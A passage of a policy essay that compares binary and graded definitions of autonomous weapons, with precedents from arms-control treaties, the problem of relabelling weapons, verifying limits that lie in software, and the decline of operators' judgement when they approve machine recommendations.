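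- Low threshold: the rule covers every weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.
- High threshold: the rule covers only weapons with full independence, which work out for themselves how to reach a goal and which nobody controls once they have started.
- Grades: the rule recognises several degrees of autonomy, such as the five from "person" to "machine", and attaches different duties to each.
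- Duty of human control: the rule does not define the machine. It requires people to keep a stated kind of control over every attack, whatever weapon they use.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) argues for regulating the human role because autonomy is too vague a notion.

### A line across a scale

*Meaningful Human Command* reports that most researchers see autonomy as a spectrum. A binary definition can still be right, because laws often draw lines across continuous scales. In a 50 kilometre an hour zone, a driver breaks the law at 51 but not at 49, even though the difference in speed is small. The limit can be lower near a school, and the fine can rise with the speed.

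A yes-or-no rule can use the grades in the seven-step record, just as a speed limit uses a speedometer reading. For example, a rule could restrict any weapon whose "select" step is graded "veto" or "machine" if more than 30 minutes can pass between a person's last look at the target area and the strike. A Harpy launched to search for two hours would be restricted. A Phalanx with an operator at the console would not be, nor would a Molniya whose operator has just locked onto a lorry.

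Existing rules already combine graded and binary definitions. Officials use the American directive's three main categories to determine whether a weapon needs senior review. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS set a low threshold for what counts as an autonomous weapon and duties that varied with the context. Lundgren and Wood's proposed base definition similarly has slots for the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, and whether the weapon targets people or objects.

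Autonomy is harder to regulate than speed. Speed is a single number that a police officer can measure from the roadside. Autonomy has several dimensions, so a drafter has to choose which to set a threshold on, and an outsider may be unable to measure the one that matters most.

### Four definitions and four cases

Whether a definition works depends on its purpose. Suppose the drafter wants to restrict attacks in which nobody has judged the particular target, without banning the missile defences that most navies use. A good rule would cover the Harpy and impose at most light duties on users of Phalanx. It would exempt a terminally guided drone if its operator had chosen the target recently, but it would cover targeting software whose recommendations people approve without judging them.

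| | Phalanx, automatic mode | Harpy, launched | Terminally guided drone, locked on by an operator | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Catches, by mistake if the rule is a ban | Catches | Leaves out, correctly | Misses |
| High threshold | Leaves out, acceptably | Misses | Leaves out, correctly | Misses |
| Grades | Catches, with light duties | Catches, with limits on area and time | Catches, with a limit on the time since the lock | Misses, unless the grades also cover software that cannot fire |
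| Duty of human control | Catches, by mistake if a person must examine every shot | Catches | Catches, but the operator's choice can satisfy the duty | Catches |

The high threshold catches nothing in the table. It gets two cases right only because it leaves out everything that armies now use.

A high threshold is also hard to word. In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard proposed a definition that covers an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and "may also" be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that no state could lawfully use such a weapon, as they do to any definition that requires learning in use. The objection works against China's definition but is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's, which makes the ability to change rules optional. Changing an internal state may be a very easy requirement to meet, since the Phalanx's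 computer arguably does so whenever it updates a missile's track.

The low threshold has the opposite problem. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the ethicist Nathan Wood points out that the American and ICRC definitions cover not only futuristic robots but also anti-radiation missiles, some anti-tank weapons, the guns that most navies use against missiles, and many loitering munitions. People who overlook this can end up arguing about different weapons. The objection that a machine cannot recognise a wounded soldier is serious for a sentry gun, but has little to do with a missile that homes in on radars.

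Wood concludes that the principle of distinction limits how armies use these weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing ones. For example, an anti-tank weapon might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Whether an army may use it near a building site depends on how important the tanks are, how much harm the army expects to civilians, and whether it has a more discriminating weapon. This is a strong argument against banning everything above the low threshold, but a weak one against using the threshold to decide which weapons need rules. Those rules can differ between weapons, just as mopeds and 40-tonne lorries are both legally "motor vehicles" but require different licences.

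The word "can" is also a problem. Lundgren and Wood note that, on a strict reading, a weapon is no longer autonomous while a fault prevents it from selecting targets. They would add "if properly functioning" to fix this, and "machine-based" to exclude dogs and the bats that the United States considered using to carry incendiary bombs in the Second World War. Without a clear meaning for "engage", even a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda might count as an autonomous weapon.

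A duty of human control is the only option that clearly covers target-recommending software, but it would also apply to weapons that nobody calls autonomous. A gun crew shelling a map reference 20 kilometres away may know less about the people there than a drone operator would. That might be a reason to demand more of gun crews, but many governments would resist a treaty on autonomous weapons that also regulated their artillery. The treaty would also have to define human control. Lundgren and Wood quote Heather Roff's description of meaningful human control as a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table, and such a phrase may be too vague to apply to a particular attack.

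### The case for a bright line

A binary definition is easier to explain to a soldier, a factory manager or a parliament than a table of grades. It can also create a stigma around forbidden weapons, because voters can understand that their government used one. Few would protest because it used a weapon in conditions that the weapon's grade did not allow.

Clear definitions matter more between states than within one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force states to obey an arms control agreement, so they generally rely on reciprocity, with each side complying because it expects the other to. This works best if both sides can recognise a violation. The report considers arms control more likely to succeed where there are clear lines, and counts the treaties on landmines and blinding lasers as successes.

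The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers applies a binary rule to a technology that varies continuously in power. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, rather than setting a maximum power. It does not ban other military lasers, such as those used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. States agreed on the protocol before blinding weapons were in wide use.

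The renunciation of blinding lasers is a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little by renouncing the lasers because they had other means of stopping enemy soldiers. By contrast, Russian and Ukrainian forces lose radio links to their drones every day, and a drone that can attack without one solves that problem. A rule based on what designers intended would also be easy to avoid, because the same drone can have one mode in which a person chooses the target and another in which software does.

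Landmines are a closer precedent. The 1997 treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not forbid a charge that a soldier watching the road sets off by wire. The treaty therefore distinguishes weapons that a person fires from weapons that the victim sets off, which is close to the "select and engage" threshold.

States first tried graded rules for anti-personnel mines. The 1996 revision of the CCW's protocol on mines let armies scatter them from aircraft or artillery only if the mines destroyed themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of no more than 10%. Armies could lay longer-lasting mines by hand if they fenced, marked and guarded the area. Many governments thought these rules too weak, and in December 1997 more than 120 of them signed a complete ban.

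Some major powers never joined the landmine ban, and ThePrint reported that several European countries have recently left it because of threats from Russia. Even a clear ban can fail when a government believes it needs the weapon. But these governments had to announce their withdrawal and give six months' notice, whereas an army that moves from one grade of autonomy to the next may never have to tell anyone. Officials can also count landmines and blow them up in front of witnesses, but a software function has no stockpile to destroy.

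### When small steps justify an arbitrary line

Supporters of a bright line often worry that if states allow a little autonomy, a series of small and reasonable steps will lead to something they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a drone with terminal guidance now flies the last kilometre alone, which takes 36 seconds, and each software update extends that distance by 10%. No single update seems worth forbidding, but after 25 of them the drone flies almost 11 kilometres alone, for six and a half minutes.

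A 60-second limit on flight time could be worth having even though the number is arbitrary and a 61-second flight would be little different. People tend to compare each update with the one before it. With a fixed limit, they would have to compare it with the original standard. The limit would also restrict operations very little if few targets required a longer flight.

Some lines, such as "select and engage", mark a real difference, so a drafter can defend them without predicting that human judgement will gradually erode. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari divides an attacker's legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object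 in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher. A person who chooses a particular launcher can complete all four tasks before firing, but if the weapon chooses the target, the weapon must do the last task itself after launch.

An arbitrary line is also hard to justify if it would forbid many useful weapons just beyond it. States may then reject the rule, or grant so many exceptions that it restricts little. A fixed limit also adds less protection if someone regularly compares current practice with the original standard.

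Patriot's history shows the danger of gradual erosion and how little a clear line may do to prevent it. The US Army's original guidance drew a clear line against automatic mode, but it did not stop the gradual shift towards that mode because the Army could set its own guidance aside. A treaty would be harder to set aside, but it would help only if its line concerned what was changing. A ban on weapons with no operator would never have applied to Patriot, since its crews stayed at their consoles.

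### The case for grades, and the problem of relabelling

A graded definition can distinguish between weapons that a binary one treats alike. Phalanx and a drone that hunts lorries both select and engage targets, but Phalanx fires at incoming missiles at sea, while the drone may encounter families fleeing a battle. A graded rule could allow Phalanx to fire with an operator watching, limit the Harpy's search to a small area for an hour, and require a person to choose each lorry the drone attacks.

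The duties can also concern what a weapon does when it reaches its limits. Sari suggests programming a weapon to break off any attack that requires a legal judgement it cannot make. A drone that can recognise a launcher but cannot weigh civilian harm would have to abort if it detected a house nearby. The army would forgo some lawful attacks, but the software would have to do much less than if it had to weigh the harm.

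Brian Cox, the retired judge advocate who criticised classification by human involvement, proposes further dimensions in a piece for the Lieber Institute: a weapon's purpose, how autonomous it can be in each mode, what autonomy contributes to its functions, and how engineers programmed it. He accepts that this may seem too complex to use. Officials would probably need training to apply it consistently, and commanders would still need a short answer about what they may do.

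The main objection to graded definitions is that people will relabel weapons to escape stricter duties. According to Just Security, contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and some weapons that could operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If the "veto" grade carries lighter duties than the "machine" grade, a manufacturer can add an abort button that works until three seconds before impact and claim the "veto" grade.

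A binary definition also tempts states to mislabel weapons. An abort button is enough to take a weapon outside China's definition, and Sari worries that states could escape a definition that lists several functions by giving a person a nominal part in one of them. A scale with five grades has four boundaries where a state could mislabel a weapon, compared with one in a binary definition. But a false label under a binary definition can remove every duty at once, while moving a weapon down one grade removes only the duties that separate the two grades. Mislabelling is therefore more tempting under a binary rule, though it is probably harder to notice under a graded one. Either rule can reduce the problem by giving a weapon the stricter label unless the army can show that an operator has time to check a target and stop the attack.

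### Verifying a limit that lies in software

Any rule about who selects the target must account for drones that differ only in their software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, which is why efforts to detect the misuse of AI across borders have emphasised hardware. Sometimes the difference is only a setting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that Sari describes, can recognise types of target from its camera images, and its users decide whether it may attack a secondary target. Inspectors cannot tell from examining the weapon which option its users will choose later.

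An inspector could check the drones' software with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code. The army would register the fingerprint of the permitted version, and the inspector would compare it with the fingerprints of the software on drones picked at random. If 5% of a large stock carried a forbidden version, checking about 60 drones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the army could load the forbidden version after the inspection, and few armies would let a rival's inspectors near their targeting code.

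Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about checking agreements on AI. Baker finds that with enough preparation, including ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, the foreseeable difficulties could fall to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. However, the study mainly concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried one small computer costing a few hundred dollars, and an army could hide thousands of such computers in a warehouse.

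Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. A drone whose battery lasts ten minutes cannot search for six hours, whatever its software. A drone without a radio receiver cannot wait for an operator's approval after launch, although the operator may have chosen its target beforehand. Drafters who care about verification therefore have a reason to limit flight time and range, and to require a working communications link for weapons described as human-supervised. Investigators can also examine wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did, but only after people have died and only if the weapon's computer survives.

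The difficulty of checking compliance does not clearly favour either graded or binary definitions. A binary definition with a low threshold depends on whether the software can select a target, which is hard to check from outside. One with a high threshold would be easy to obey but almost useless, since no army appears to have a weapon that it covers. A graded rule requires more checks, although physical constraints can partly enforce limits on area and time. A duty of human control depends on what people do in a command post, which inspectors from another country will rarely see.

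### When the machine stays the same and the operator changes

Even a state with full access to its own weapons could miss a loss of human control if it looked only at the machine. By September, the drone operator had come to approve targets at a glance, but her drone still could not fire without her approval, so it falls outside the rule under the low threshold, as it did in March. It falls even further outside under a high threshold. On a graded scale, the approval step stays at "consent". An inspector could therefore apply each definition correctly and record no change.

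Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to assess autonomous weapons by the reliability of the machine alone. He is defending the weapons, but his point can also count against them. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the software and the grade stayed the same, but the share of mistaken targets was four times as high when the operator accepted 85% of the wrong recommendations as when she accepted 20%.

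A duty of human control covers this decline in human judgement, but someone still has to detect it. An army can insist that an operator who only presses "approve" is in control. Wyatt concludes from the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 that meaningful human control requires robust verification procedures and thorough training for operators and commanders. Without these, supervisors may overestimate what a machine can do and have control only in theory.

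Drafters could add a test of the operator to any of the four options. For instance, a rule could grade an approval step as "consent" only if the crew accepted fewer than 20% of the errors planted in its latest exercise, and as "machine" otherwise. The threshold would be arbitrary, like a speed limit, and an army could coach its crews for the exercise. But if the operator's checking had declined by September as much as her few seconds per target suggest, the drone would lose its "consent" grade even though its software had not changed.
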